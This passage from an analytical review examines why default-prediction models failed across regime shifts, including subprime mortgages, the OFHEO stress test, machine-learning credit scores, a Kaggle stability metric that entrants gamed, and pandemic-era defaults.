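| 2005 | 639 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 636 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The model predicted a falling default rate for most of the boom, partly because borrowers' credit scores were rising. The rest of the predicted fall probably came from lower interest rates, which also reduce the model's estimate of risk. By 2004 the model missed more than half of the defaults, and by 2006 more than three-quarters. The 2006 figure may understate the error, because the data end in May 2008 and loans from the second half of 2006 had less than 24 months in which to default.

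These figures are from the 2009 draft. The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), reports the same systematic underprediction and adds that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization grew.

Re-estimating the coefficients each year reduced the average error from 14.7 to 8.3 points for loans issued in 2005 and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for loans issued in 2006, but the errors were still too large. No lender could have done even this well at the time, because the model for 2006 loans used the 24-month outcomes of loans issued in 2005, which nobody fully knew until the end of 2007.

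### Which borrowers the model got wrong

The theory implies larger errors where soft information matters more, for borrowers with low credit scores, small deposits and few documents. For loans issued in 2006, a credit score 70 points lower added about 7.8 points to the error. A loan-to-value ratio ten points higher added about 1.9 points. (The draft's text describes the effect of loan-to-value as a reduction, but the coefficients are positive in all six years.)

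The larger errors for borrowers with low credit scores are weaker evidence of lost soft information than they appear, because a base-rate shift alone could produce them. In 2006 the odds of default were about six times what the frozen model predicted. A uniform sixfold rise in the odds would add about 9 percentage points to the error for a borrower whose score was 70 points below average, slightly more than the 7.8 that Rajan and colleagues found.

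Rajan and colleagues regressed actual defaults on the model's predictions, which lets the general level of default adjust. The pseudo R², a measure of fit, was 7% for the loans used to build the model but only about 3% for loans issued in 2001 and 1% for those issued in 2006. This drop suggests that the model became worse at ranking loans by risk, and a new constant would not have restored the lost fit.

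Comparing full- and low-documentation loans is also more informative than comparing loans by credit score. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in the same areas, so local unemployment and house prices should have affected them similarly. Low-documentation borrowers also had higher credit scores and lower loan-to-value ratios on average, so a uniform rise in the odds of default should not have produced larger errors for them. The table gives the average errors for each kind of loan, with models re-estimated every year.

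| Loans issued in | Error, low documentation (points) | Error, full documentation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 2002 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| 2006 | 20.1 | 9.8 |

There was no gap in 2001 or 2002, though lenders were already selling many more loans. The 2001 recession may have contributed to the model's errors in those two years, because the model did not include unemployment. The gap opened in 2003 and reached ten points by 2006, as the theory predicts.

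Rajan and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the same method to a period when its predictions should have been accurate. They used loans issued in earlier years to predict defaults on low-documentation loans issued in 1999 and 2000. The average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, against actual default rates of 11.0% and 11.9%, and neither differed significantly from zero. For full-documentation loans, the error was about zero in 1999 and 1.8 points in 2000. These results confirm that the method doesn't produce large errors by itself. But securitization was low and the economy was growing in both years, so it's unclear from this test which of the two kept the errors small.

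### The dispute over house prices

House prices fell during the crash, which made it harder for borrowers in difficulty to avoid default. A borrower who owes $180,000 on a house worth $200,000 and can't keep up the payments can sell the house or refinance. If prices fall by 15%, the house is worth $170,000 and a sale no longer repays the loan. Job losses and illnesses that would have led to a sale then lead to default.

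Rajan and colleagues reply that the composite Case-Shiller index of US house prices first showed a 24-month fall in August 2007. Loans issued in 2004 or earlier therefore had two years of rising prices, but the model still underpredicted their defaults. Borrowers can default while prices rise if their loan carries a penalty for early repayment, as over 70% of these loans did, or if they have since borrowed more against the house.

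For each of the later loans, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual growth in house prices in the borrower's state over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known. They also kept re-estimating the model every year.

| | Loans issued in 2005 | Loans issued in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual default rate | 21.1% | 33.2% |
| Error with 1997–2000 coefficients (points) | 14.7 | 25.5 |
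| Error with yearly re-estimation (points) | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Error with re-estimation and future house prices (points) | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Adding house prices removed about half of the error that remained after re-estimation, leaving 59% of it for loans issued in 2005 and 40% for loans issued in 2006. It made little difference for loans issued from 2001 to 2004.

The remaining error may have causes other than lost soft information. The model was fitted to loans from a period when house prices mostly rose, so its estimate of how prices affect default had to be extrapolated to a large fall. Prices also fell much further in some towns than in their states as a whole. Rajan and colleagues accept that securitization and house prices may have worsened each other's effects, which their test does not measure.

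Other researchers think house prices played the larger role. Mayer, Pence and Sherlund, whose work Rajan and colleagues cite, point out that falling prices also contributed to the rise in subprime defaults. In *Making sense of the subprime crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009) concluded that the data available at the time were enough to predict that a large fall in prices would cause a large rise in foreclosures. Analysts understood this too, but thought a large fall unlikely.

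Gerardi and colleagues also found that loans from 2005 and 2006 were riskier, particularly because borrowers had more debt relative to the value of the home, but that underwriting standards alone could not explain the rise in foreclosures. The average default rate on loans issued in 2006 was higher than the rate for even the riskiest category of loans issued in 2004, so a change in the mix of recorded characteristics could not have produced the higher rate. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Did Weak Lending Standards Really Drive the Crisis?*, Gerardi, Willen and colleagues estimate that the same fall in house prices would have raised foreclosures substantially even if lenders had kept their 2002 standards. The rise would have been much smaller without subprime loans, because subprime borrowers are far more sensitive to falling prices.

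Gerardi and colleagues found that models of individual loans would have underpredicted the rise in foreclosures, and that models that follow a household for as long as it owns the home did better. A loan-level model counts a refinanced mortgage as repaid, even if the same household later defaults on the new one. Loan records therefore make struggling borrowers look safer than they are during a boom, when they can easily refinance.

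Both accounts can be partly right. The fall in house prices explains why defaults jumped for loans issued in 2005 and 2006. It cannot explain the smaller errors of the preceding years, and it does not easily explain why errors for low-documentation loans grew to twice those for full-documentation loans in the same places. On the evidence, house prices explain more of the crash than changes in lending do, while changes in lending explain much of the deterioration before it.

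### The same failure without private securitization

If private securitization caused the models to fail, they should have worked better after that market collapsed around 2008. The private pools that Rajan and colleagues had studied, which were outside the government-backed system, took about 42% of first mortgages in 2006 but only 2% in 2019. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested this prediction on US mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016, including loans that banks kept and loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought.

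Kiefer and Mayock fitted a separate logit model to the loans from each of 13 years and used each model to predict defaults in the other 12 years. They counted a loan as defaulted if it fell 90 days behind, entered foreclosure or went through a bankruptcy within 24 months. A second set of models added the actual changes in house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates over those 24 months.

| Model fitted on | Used to predict | Future economy included? | Error, purchase loans | Error, refinanced loans |
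|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 loans | 2007 loans | No | −37% | −52% |
| 2006 loans | 2007 loans | Yes | −12% | −32% |
| 2005 loans | 2015 loans | Yes | +109% | +86% |
| 2009 loans | 2015 loans | Yes | +42% | +52% |

A negative error means the model predicted too few defaults. Giving the model actual future economic conditions removed about two-thirds of the error for purchase loans between 2006 and 2007, but much less for refinanced loans. The last row is hard to reconcile with Rajan and colleagues' explanation, because private securitization had almost disappeared before 2009 and the model still predicted far too many defaults.

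Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to a changing link between what lenders measure when they issue a loan and what happens to the borrower later. For example, a loan for the full value of a house is fairly safe if prices then rise but dangerous if they fall. Their coefficients changed accordingly. Among purchase loans issued in 2007, the probability of default was about 18 percentage points higher for loans of more than 99% of the home's value than for loans of less than 60%. For loans issued in 2016, the difference was 0.9 points. The default rate also fell, from 11.8% to 1.8%, but the difference shrank proportionally more, so a small deposit had become less important even relative to the default rate.

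This finding limits the securitization account but does not refute it. Kiefer and Mayock show that a model can fail for other reasons, but their data start in 2004, when the change in lending that Rajan and colleagues describe was already well under way. Some of the later overprediction could also be the same mechanism in reverse, because lenders became stricter after the crisis and borrowers who looked the same on paper may have become safer.

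The two studies differ more directly on the remedy. Rajan and colleagues warned that a longer history would mix incompatible periods, while Kiefer and Mayock found that fitting a logit model to loans from good and bad years together generally made its predictions more stable. Both can be right, because a mixed sample averages different conditions, which avoids the worst errors but may not describe any particular year well. In calm years a recent sample can be enough. Kiefer and Mayock's model of 2012 purchase loans came within 20% of actual defaults in each of the next four years.

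### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them for investors, and in mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them. A 1992 law created a regulator for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to design a stress test to calculate whether each company had enough capital to survive ten years of very bad conditions.

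Both companies reported holding far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force, from late 2002 to mid-2008. On September 6, 2008, the government declared them insolvent and took control of them. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that dealt with 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had fitted a multinomial logit model, a version of the logit for more than two outcomes, to loans issued between 1979 and 1997. It gave the chance each quarter that a borrower would default or repay early. The inputs included the age of the loan, the original loan-to-value ratio, whether the owner was an investor, and the probability that the borrower now owed more than the house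 was worth:

probability of negative equity = N( ln( loan balance / estimated house value ) / σ )

N is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ measures how widely the prices of individual houses vary around the regional index. If a borrower owes 90% of the estimated value and σ is 0.10, the probability that the borrower owes more than the house is worth is about 15%. If regional prices fall by 10%, the balance equals the estimated value and the probability rises to 50%.

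OFHEO sorted loans into eight groups by this probability, and the top group contained all loans above 35%. The loan in the example reaches that group after the 10% fall, so a further fall in prices would not raise its predicted risk. The formula separated safe loans from endangered ones, but it assigned the same risk whether a house was worth slightly less than its mortgage or far less.

### Old coefficients

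OFHEO never re-estimated the model after 1999. To measure the effect, Frame and colleagues ran the original model with actual house prices and interest rates, so that any error came from the model rather than from a wrong economic forecast. For loans held at the end of 2007, it predicted that about 0.5% would default within two years, and about 2% did. For loans held at the end of 2008, it predicted about the same rate, and about 2.5% defaulted.

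Frame and colleagues then refitted the same formula every quarter, using a moving seven-year window and a separate set of loans that the two companies had bought. This roughly halved the error for the period after 2006. The effect of the deposit changed the most. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of the home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%, and in the data from 2001 to 2008 it was 16 times as likely.

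They next added credit scores, documentation and local unemployment, and replaced house prices for large regions with county prices. This version predicted the sharp rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007 but predicted too many defaults for 2008–10. Unemployment and county prices made most of the difference, while credit scores and documentation added little. That fits the idea that the change in subprime lending mattered less for the safer loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought. It also suggests that the subprime test by Rajan and colleagues missed part of the effect of falling prices because it used state-wide prices.

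### A scenario that was too mild

The law required the test to reflect the worst regional losses on record. OFHEO chose loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma, and assumed that house prices everywhere would follow their 1984–1993 path in a region of the south-central United States. On that path, prices rise 2% over the first ten quarters and then fall 11% from their peak. After 2006, US prices began falling immediately and dropped almost 18%.

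Frame and colleagues find the assumed early rise in house prices harder to defend than the size of the later fall, because mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years. They do not consider the size of the fall a flaw in itself, since hardly anyone expected prices to fall 18% nationally, and a scenario severe enough to make failure impossible might cost more in lost lending than it saved.

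To measure how each problem affected the capital requirement, they calculated when expected losses on these mortgages would first have exceeded the legal minimum capital of 0.45% of the loans guaranteed.

| Model | With OFHEO's house prices | With the actual fall after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Original coefficients | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Coefficients refitted each quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | About three or four quarters earlier |
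| Refitted, with extra inputs | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

The original test would have given a warning in the quarter in which the companies failed. Either refitting the coefficients or using a harsher scenario would have moved the warning three quarters earlier. The harsher scenario added about two percentage points to the share of loans expected to default over ten years. Refitting added between one and three points up to 2006 and about six by the end of 2008, so the old coefficients became a bigger problem than the original scenario as the crash went on.

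Even the best version gave at most two years' notice, because the test ignored loans the companies had not yet bought. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. A test run in 2005 could show that the loans the companies already owned were sound, but it did not cover the later loans that would cause the companies to fail. In 2002, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, had advised against adding future loans because it considered any assumption about them speculative.

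Frame and colleagues offer likely explanations for why OFHEO never updated the model, though they have no direct evidence. The law required OFHEO to describe the test in enough detail for anyone to run it, so it published every equation and coefficient, and any change had to go through public consultation. Congress controlled OFHEO's budget, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007.

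### Separating the causes

Three problems can make a model underpredict defaults by the same amount. People may have changed their behaviour, as lenders did when they stopped collecting soft information. The economy may have moved outside the range in the model's data, as it did when house prices fell nationwide. Or the model's builder may keep using old coefficients when newer data already show a change, as OFHEO did.

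For subprime loans issued in 2006, the frozen model's error was 25.5 points. Re-estimating the model every year removed 10.4 of them, and knowing future house prices removed another 9.0. The remaining 6.1 points are a rough estimate of the error that neither new data nor a perfect forecast of house prices could remove.

This split is approximate. The loans used for re-estimation included some whose borrowers had already seen prices fall and some from lenders who had stopped checking, so the 10.4 points include part of both other causes. The 6.1 points may include the effects of local price falls, job losses and a badly extrapolated house-price coefficient.

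The causes need different remedies. Re-estimating the model updates old coefficients, but with a 24-month definition of default, the update is always about two years late. For conditions outside the data, the model builder has to choose a scenario by judgement, and a formula with a top category like OFHEO's cannot fully reflect a severe scenario. Changed behaviour is the hardest to correct for, because the evidence appears only after the new loans have gone bad. Rajan and colleagues advise lenders and regulators to watch for changes in incentives and to be extra conservative until enough loans from the new regime have a track record.

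### When using a model changes what it predicts

Lucas was concerned with changes in policy, but using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this problem. In one example, a bank charges more to applicants its model rates as risky, which makes their loans harder to repay and default more likely.

An ordinary model is fitted to data from one fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the coefficients θ of the model in use, so it becomes D(θ). The model's average loss is then

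PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

where z is a borrower's characteristics and outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction about that borrower. A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data that its own use produces gives the same coefficients again.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting reaches a stable model if people respond weakly enough to it, specifically if ε < γ/β. ε limits how far the distribution can move when the coefficients change, γ measures how sharply the loss function curves, and β limits how quickly its slope changes. If the response is stronger, each new model can change behaviour so much that its predictions become wrong.

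In the interview example, a predicted default rate of 5% becomes wrong once buyers price loans on that prediction alone, because lenders then drop the interviews and 12% of borrowers default. A prediction of 12% stays accurate because lenders who don't interview produce that rate, but the lending is worse than it was with interviews.

Perdomo and colleagues describe a distribution that responds to a model's coefficients, which only partly matches what happened with subprime mortgages. Lenders' behaviour changed partly because loan buyers relied on models that used hard information, but mainly because lenders could sell a growing share of their loans. That share grew over ten years and did not depend on the value of any coefficient.

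Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could see every coefficient in OFHEO's stress test, which set their capital requirements, so they could tell which risks would not raise those requirements. For example, the default formula had no input for credit scores, so two loans that differed only in the borrower's score had the same predicted risk. Frame and colleagues argue that this would have allowed the companies to take risks that the model captured badly. How far the companies did so is unclear. The 10th-percentile credit score on their new loans fell from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007, a modest decline compared with the fall in lending standards elsewhere in the market.

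## Machine-learning credit models tested on later years

The mortgage models that failed in 2007 and 2008 were logit formulas with a modest number of inputs. Lenders now know far more about each borrower and can use more flexible methods. A logit gives each characteristic a fixed effect on the log-odds of default unless the analyst adds more complicated terms. A decision tree sorts borrowers with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has used more than 90% of its credit limit and, if so, whether it has enough cash to cover a quarter of its short-term debt. It can find thresholds and combinations that the analyst did not specify. A random forest averages hundreds of trees fitted to random parts of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it.

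This flexibility could help or hurt after a regime shift. If the extra patterns reflect how borrowers get into trouble, they should still hold in a recession. If they are specific to the fitting period, a flexible model's accuracy could fall further than a simple model's, as happened with Hand's tree, whose lead over a simple rule faded.

### A Chinese lender and the rules of November 2017

In *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches before and after a sudden change in the law. They used records of about 344,000 personal loans that a large, unnamed Chinese online lender made between May and September 2017, and followed repayment until October 2018. The borrowers were risky, and 22% of the loans defaulted.

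The lender scored applicants with decision trees. It started from 300 variables and kept 20, of which 13 came from borrowers' bank cards and seven from their phones and online shopping. Gambacorta and colleagues compared the score with two logit models, one using only the card data that a bank would have and the other using all 20 variables.

| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's machine-learning score | 20 variables | 0.639 |
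| Logit, all data | The same 20 variables | 0.607 |
| Logit, card data only | 13 variables | 0.594 |

None of these models ranks borrowers well, but the comparison probably understates the score's lead. Gambacorta and colleagues tested the logits on the same loans they fitted them to, but the lender built its score beforehand. The sample also includes only borrowers the score had approved, which narrows the range of scores and makes them harder to tell apart. However, the lender had more data to train on, which favors the score.

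On November 17, 2017, China's central bank published draft rules for asset management products worth $15 trillion. The largely unexpected rules stopped financial institutions from using these products to fund other lenders, including online ones. The central bank also capped the annual cost of loans from peer-to-peer lenders at 36%. Credit became scarce for risky borrowers, and many sole proprietors who had relied on renewing their loans defaulted. At the lender in the study, the default rate rose by three percentage points by the end of December and took about a year to return to its old level. Some borrowers paying more than 36% may have stopped paying on purpose, but defaults rose and fell similarly among those paying less.

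Before the announcement, the lender's score and the logit using all the data ranked borrowers about equally well, and both did better than the logit using only card data. Afterwards all three got worse, but the score worsened less than either logit. The extra data therefore explain most of the score's advantage before the announcement, and the machine-learning method explains much of it afterwards. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that trees capture non-linear relations that matter more under stress.

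They also looked at the risk each model had assigned to the people who defaulted. For the logit with all the data, the median was 24.5% for people who defaulted in October and November 2017 and 23.9% for those who defaulted in the next two months. For the score, the median barely moved from 25.5%. The logits, unlike the score, thus rated the later defaulters as slightly safer. The difference is statistically clear but very small in practice.

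The fall in accuracy is hard to attribute to the rule change alone, because the lender made all the loans within five months. By January 2018 the rules had changed and every loan was at least three months old. A model may rank late defaulters less accurately than early ones because its information about them is older, so some of the decline could have happened without the new rules. This is Breeden's problem of separating the effect of a loan's age from that of the calendar date. It affects the comparison between models less, unless tree models are better at identifying late defaulters.

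In a second test, Gambacorta and colleagues made the comparison fairer in one respect by fitting the logits to 10,000 random customers from 2015 and 2016, then applying the frozen coefficients to the 2017 loans. This time the score did better than the logits even before the rule change, and its lead widened afterwards. But 10,000 customers is a small sample, so part of that lead may come from the amount of data rather than the method.

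The score's advantage also depended on how long a borrower had held a bank account. All three models ranked borrowers better when that history was long, but the score's lead shrank as the history grew, except among the shortest histories. A long record gives a simple model much of the information that the trees had to derive from indirect evidence.

### Italian companies with and without credit records

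*Corporate default forecasting with machine learning* (Moscatelli, Narizzano and colleagues, 2019) compared machine-learning models with standard statistical ones on Italian companies. Machine learning ranked companies by default risk much better when the models had only figures from company accounts. The advantage shrank when the models also had data from the Credit Register, a Bank of Italy database that records how much of its credit limit a company has used and whether it has missed payments. The advantage was negligible when the dataset was small.

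A follow-up paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Cascarino, Moscatelli and Parlapiano, 2022), examined what a random forest had learned that a logit had not. It used 24 financial ratios and eight measures of credit behaviour, and counted a company as in default if more than 5% of its bank debt was non-performing for at least three months of the year.

The logit's estimate of default risk always fell as sales growth rose, but the forest's was U-shaped, with above-average risk for companies whose sales were collapsing or soaring. Very fast growth often follows an unusually bad year, so it can indicate an unstable business. For one company whose sales had risen by 75%, growth added 0.33 percentage points to the forest's estimate and took 0.28 points off the logit's. The forest's estimate also rose sharply once a company's cash fell below a quarter of its short-term debt.

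Cascarino and colleagues then refitted the forest every year from 2009 to 2019, a period that included the surge in Italian defaults in 2012–13 after the European debt crisis. To measure a variable's importance, they shuffled its values among companies and recorded how far the AUC fell. The share of its credit limit that a company had used was the most important variable every year, and its importance hardly changed. The importance of cash relative to short-term debt changed the most and was higher in the crisis. The relations between the variables and default had similar shapes in 2012–13 and in 2018–19, when defaults were at their lowest, although the effect of cash was stronger in the crisis.

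These results match what Leow and Crook found on British credit cards, where the relationship between a borrower's past card use and default held through the financial crisis, but the relationship between income and default did not. Whatever the method, data on how borrowers use credit seem to remain reliable through a shift better than data on their general circumstances. This is a problem for machine learning, which improves predictions most when records of credit use are thin and it has to rely on the less stable data.

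Moscatelli and colleagues argued that the forest adapts quickly when the relation between the inputs and default changes, but it adapts because someone refits it every year. The Italian results therefore show little about how a forest that was not refitted would have performed in 2012. Columba, Cugliari and Di Virgilio (2026), in *Credit Risk Assessment with Stacked Machine Learning*, found that tree ensembles and neural networks also ranked companies better than the statistical model that the Bank of Italy uses in assessing collateral. But a better ranking under one set of conditions doesn't show how a model would perform, without refitting, after conditions change.

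### Four ways to maintain a LendingClub model

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested how often a lender should update a machine-learning model. They used 1,347,681 loans that LendingClub, an American online lender, had issued between June 2007 and December 2018. About 20% of them defaulted. They fitted a gradient-boosting model with ten inputs, including credit score, income and the purpose of the loan, to the loans issued before 2010. Then they tested it separately on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018 under four policies:

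- Never update the model.
- Recalibrate it every year on the previous year's outcomes.
- Retrain it every year on loans from the previous three years.
- Update it only when a trigger goes off. The trigger combines a measure of how far the borrowers' characteristics have moved, a relative of the PSI, with checks on the model's accuracy.

Rahman and Tabassum measured calibration error by sorting each year's loans into 15 bands of predicted risk and averaging the gap between the predicted and actual default rates, weighted by the number of loans in each band. They calculated "volatility" as the average absolute yearly change in the AUC plus the average absolute yearly change in the calibration error. They assigned a cost of five units to each retraining and one unit to each recalibration.

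| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error (points) | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate yearly | 0.608 | 2.6 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain yearly | 0.661 | 2.5 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 3.2 | 0.029 | 12 |

The frozen model's AUC drifted down after 2012. Recalibration reduced the calibration error by about a quarter and, as expected, left the AUC alone. Yearly retraining raised the AUC by 0.053. The triggered policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice in nine years, and got about 60% of that gain. (At the stated prices those three updates cost seven units. The extra five probably pay for the first fit, which the policy of never updating got for free.)

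Yearly recalibration made the calibration error vary more from year to year. Rahman and Tabassum think the recalibration adjusted too much to noise in a single year's loans. The delay between measuring the error and applying the correction could also be responsible. If defaults are unusually high one year and normal the next, a correction based on the first year raises the second year's estimates when they no longer need raising.

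Rahman and Tabassum recommend selective updates over constant retraining, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. They assumed that a year's outcomes are known as soon as the year ends, but LendingClub's loans ran for three or five years. At the start of 2015, hardly any of the loans from 2012–14 had reached the end of their term, so a real lender could not have trained on their final outcomes. They also chose the trigger's thresholds after comparing 23 update sequences over the same nine years, which no lender could have done in advance. The 95% confidence intervals for volatility also overlap almost completely, at 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining and 0.026 to 0.069 for the triggered policy.

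LendingClub was also a very small lender before 2010, so the frozen model had few loans to learn from. Retraining gave the model newer data and much more of it, so the study can't show which change raised the AUC. The study has no logit model for comparison either.

The volatility measure penalizes a model whose AUC rises from 0.61 to 0.66 as much as one whose AUC falls by the same amount. It also ignores how high the AUC is, so a model that does no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5 every year, would get a perfect score.

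### The Home Credit competition

In 2024, Home Credit, a consumer lender with many customers who have little credit history, ran a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. The lender wanted a model that would not need replacing soon, so it scored entries on stability as well as accuracy. *Home Credit Risk Stability II*, Medina and Kwong's summary of one entry, reports that entrants received about 1.5 million past applications, of which about 3% had ended in default.

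The organisers calculated the Gini coefficient for each week of the test period and fitted a straight line through the weekly values. The score was

score = average weekly Gini + 88 × min(0, a) − 0.5 × σ

where a is the slope of the line, or the change in the Gini per week, and σ is the standard deviation of the weekly values around the line. A rising line earned nothing extra. A falling one cost a lot, since a drop of 0.001 a week took 0.088 off the score.

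The flaw is that an entrant can remove a downward slope by making the early weeks worse. For example, if a model's Gini falls steadily from 0.70 to 0.60 over 101 weeks, the entrant could worsen the earlier predictions until the Gini is 0.60 throughout.

| | Original model | Early weeks spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Gini in the first week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Gini in the last week | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average Gini | 0.65 | 0.60 |
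| Slope per week | −0.001 | 0 |
| Penalty for the slope | 0.088 | 0 |
| Score | 0.562 | 0.600 |

The spoiled model scores higher even though it ranks borrowers worse in almost every week and better in none. If the Gini falls steadily by |a| per week over N weeks, lowering every week's Gini to the final value reduces the average by |a|(N − 1)/2 and removes a penalty of 88|a|. This raises the score whenever the test period is shorter than 177 weeks.

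Some entrants spoiled their predictions with one line of code that subtracted a small amount from every predicted risk in the earlier part of the test period and set any negative result to zero. Subtracting the same amount from everyone in a week leaves their order unchanged, but setting negative values to zero ties the safest applicants, which removes the ranking among them. The default rate was about 3%, so this affected many applicants.

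A lender could never do this in practice, because it has to score applicants when they apply, without knowing whether its model will rank people less accurately next year. The organisers made the same point. They announced that they would extend the competition and change the test data to look more like live scoring, in which only past results are available. They also invited proposals for a better formula.

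One safeguard would be to use only measures that cannot rise when a model's ranking of borrowers gets worse in any week. The average Gini over the worst quarter of weeks meets this condition and still rewards a model that performs well in bad periods. It would not detect poor calibration, however, because the Gini depends only on how the model ranks borrowers, not on whether its predicted default rates are accurate.

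### Models that look equal until conditions change

Suppose an entrant to such a contest builds two models that do equally well on a hold-out sample. They may still behave differently later. Take a lender whose past borrowers either had both a long time in their job and large savings, or had neither. Let T be 1 for long job tenure and S be 1 for large savings. These two formulas then fit the old data equally well:

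log-odds of default = −2 − T

log-odds of default = −2 − S

A formula based on job tenure and one based on savings both give a 4.7% risk to borrowers with long tenure and savings, and 11.9% to borrowers with neither. Any blend of the two formulas gives the same predictions. For applicants who arrive later with long tenure but no savings, the tenure formula predicts 4.7% and the savings formula predicts 11.9%. A hold-out sample from the old period cannot show which is right, because it contains no such applicants.

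Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, named this problem underspecification in 2020. They trained groups of machine-learning models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made in training. The models in each group did almost equally well on hold-out data. Their results differed much more on deliberately altered tests, for instance when image classifiers were given corrupted pictures, or when models that detect eye disease were given photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data.

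Their simplest example is an epidemic model that uses no machine learning. Early case numbers show how fast infections are growing, but many combinations of infection rate and length of illness produce the same early growth and different peaks. Logit models of credit risk have the same weakness when their inputs move together. Zhang and Thomas got almost the same results in 2008 whether they added GDP growth or a pair of other economic variables to their scorecard, but the two versions could easily disagree in a recession in which share prices held up. Flexible models have more ways to fit the same data, so the problem is probably worse for them.

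This affects how reliable the LendingClub results are. Rahman and Tabassum kept the random seed fixed, so it isn't clear whether the 0.020 gap in AUC between yearly retraining and triggered updates is larger than the gap two seeds would produce. Gambacorta and colleagues likewise had only one machine-learning score, the one the lender had built. A lender could easily check its own exposure by fitting the same model with 20 seeds and comparing the predictions on a later vintage. A wide spread would be a warning, though a narrow one would only rule out problems from changes that had already occurred by then.

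### Beyond the range of past data

Tree models cannot extrapolate to conditions worse than any in their data. If unemployment never passed 7% in the fitting period, a tree's highest split on unemployment might be at 6.5%, and a rate of 12% would then add no more risk than 7%. OFHEO's stress test had the same problem with its top category for negative equity. A logit extrapolates along a straight line in the log-odds, which is better than a tree if the line is right and worse if the coefficient has the wrong sign, as in Leow and Crook's pre-crisis model.

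Within the range of past data, tree models can respond more strongly than a logit. In *Learning probability of default and stress testing*, a European Central Bank working paper, Nocciola and Scaglioni fitted a random forest and a logit to a sample of 10,000 European companies. They counted a company as in default in any quarter when its cash and operating inflows did not cover its financial expenses. For forecasts made at four dates in 2021, the forest's typical error in the overall default rate was 0.25 percentage points, against 0.31 for the logit. Under scenarios from the 2023 stress test of European banks, the forest predicted a much larger rise in defaults than the logit did. The forest's prediction may be more realistic, but it can't be checked against actual defaults because the scenarios never happened.

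Nocciola and Scaglioni also cite a 2019 study by Beutel and colleagues, in which machine-learning methods fitted past banking crises well but forecast later ones less accurately than a logit model did. Crises are rare, so a flexible method can easily overfit the few in its data.

Newer methods may have the same limits. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial datasets. They predict default by using a lender's past loans as examples, with little or no further fitting. That may help a lender with few loans, but the examples are out of date if the relation between borrowers' characteristics and default has changed since those loans were made.

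None of these studies trained a flexible model and a simple one on the same data before a long downturn, then tested both unchanged through it. Gambacorta and colleagues came closest, but they studied only one lender and a shock that faded within a year. Their results mainly concern how well the models ranked borrowers by risk, so it is unclear whether the lender's score would have predicted the right number of defaults after November 2017.

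## Pandemic relief and the AI lender Upstart

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, tests of machine-learning credit models had not covered a long downturn. The pandemic did not provide one, because governments supported borrowers so heavily that defaults fell, even though US output shrank by about 9% in the first half of 2020 and unemployment passed 14% in April. Models that linked defaults to the economy therefore predicted far too many. When the support ended, models that had learned from the good repayment records of 2020 and 2021 were liable to predict too few. Upstart, an American company that prices personal loans with machine learning, experienced both the support and its withdrawal.

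### A recession with fewer defaults

*Did Fintech Loans Default More During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein, 2023) gathers figures showing that loan repayment improved even as many Americans lost income. A fifth of working Americans lost a job or were furloughed between March and early April 2020. The share of tax filings with a drop in income of more than 10% rose from 26% in 2019 to 33% in 2020. Yet the delinquency rate on consumer loans at commercial banks fell from 2.46% in early 2020 to 1.69% a year later.

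Government money is the most likely explanation. Congress sent most adults three payments of up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400, raised unemployment benefits and supported small businesses. The share of adults who would cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent rose from 64% in early April 2020 to 70% in July.

Some governments also made it harder for companies to fail. Germany temporarily excused many companies harmed by the pandemic from the duty to file for insolvency, and Britain restricted creditors' petitions to close companies down. In England and Wales, about 17,000 companies became insolvent in 2019 and about 12,600 in 2020, even though British output fell by about a tenth that year. The number reached about 22,000 in 2022, after the protections had ended.

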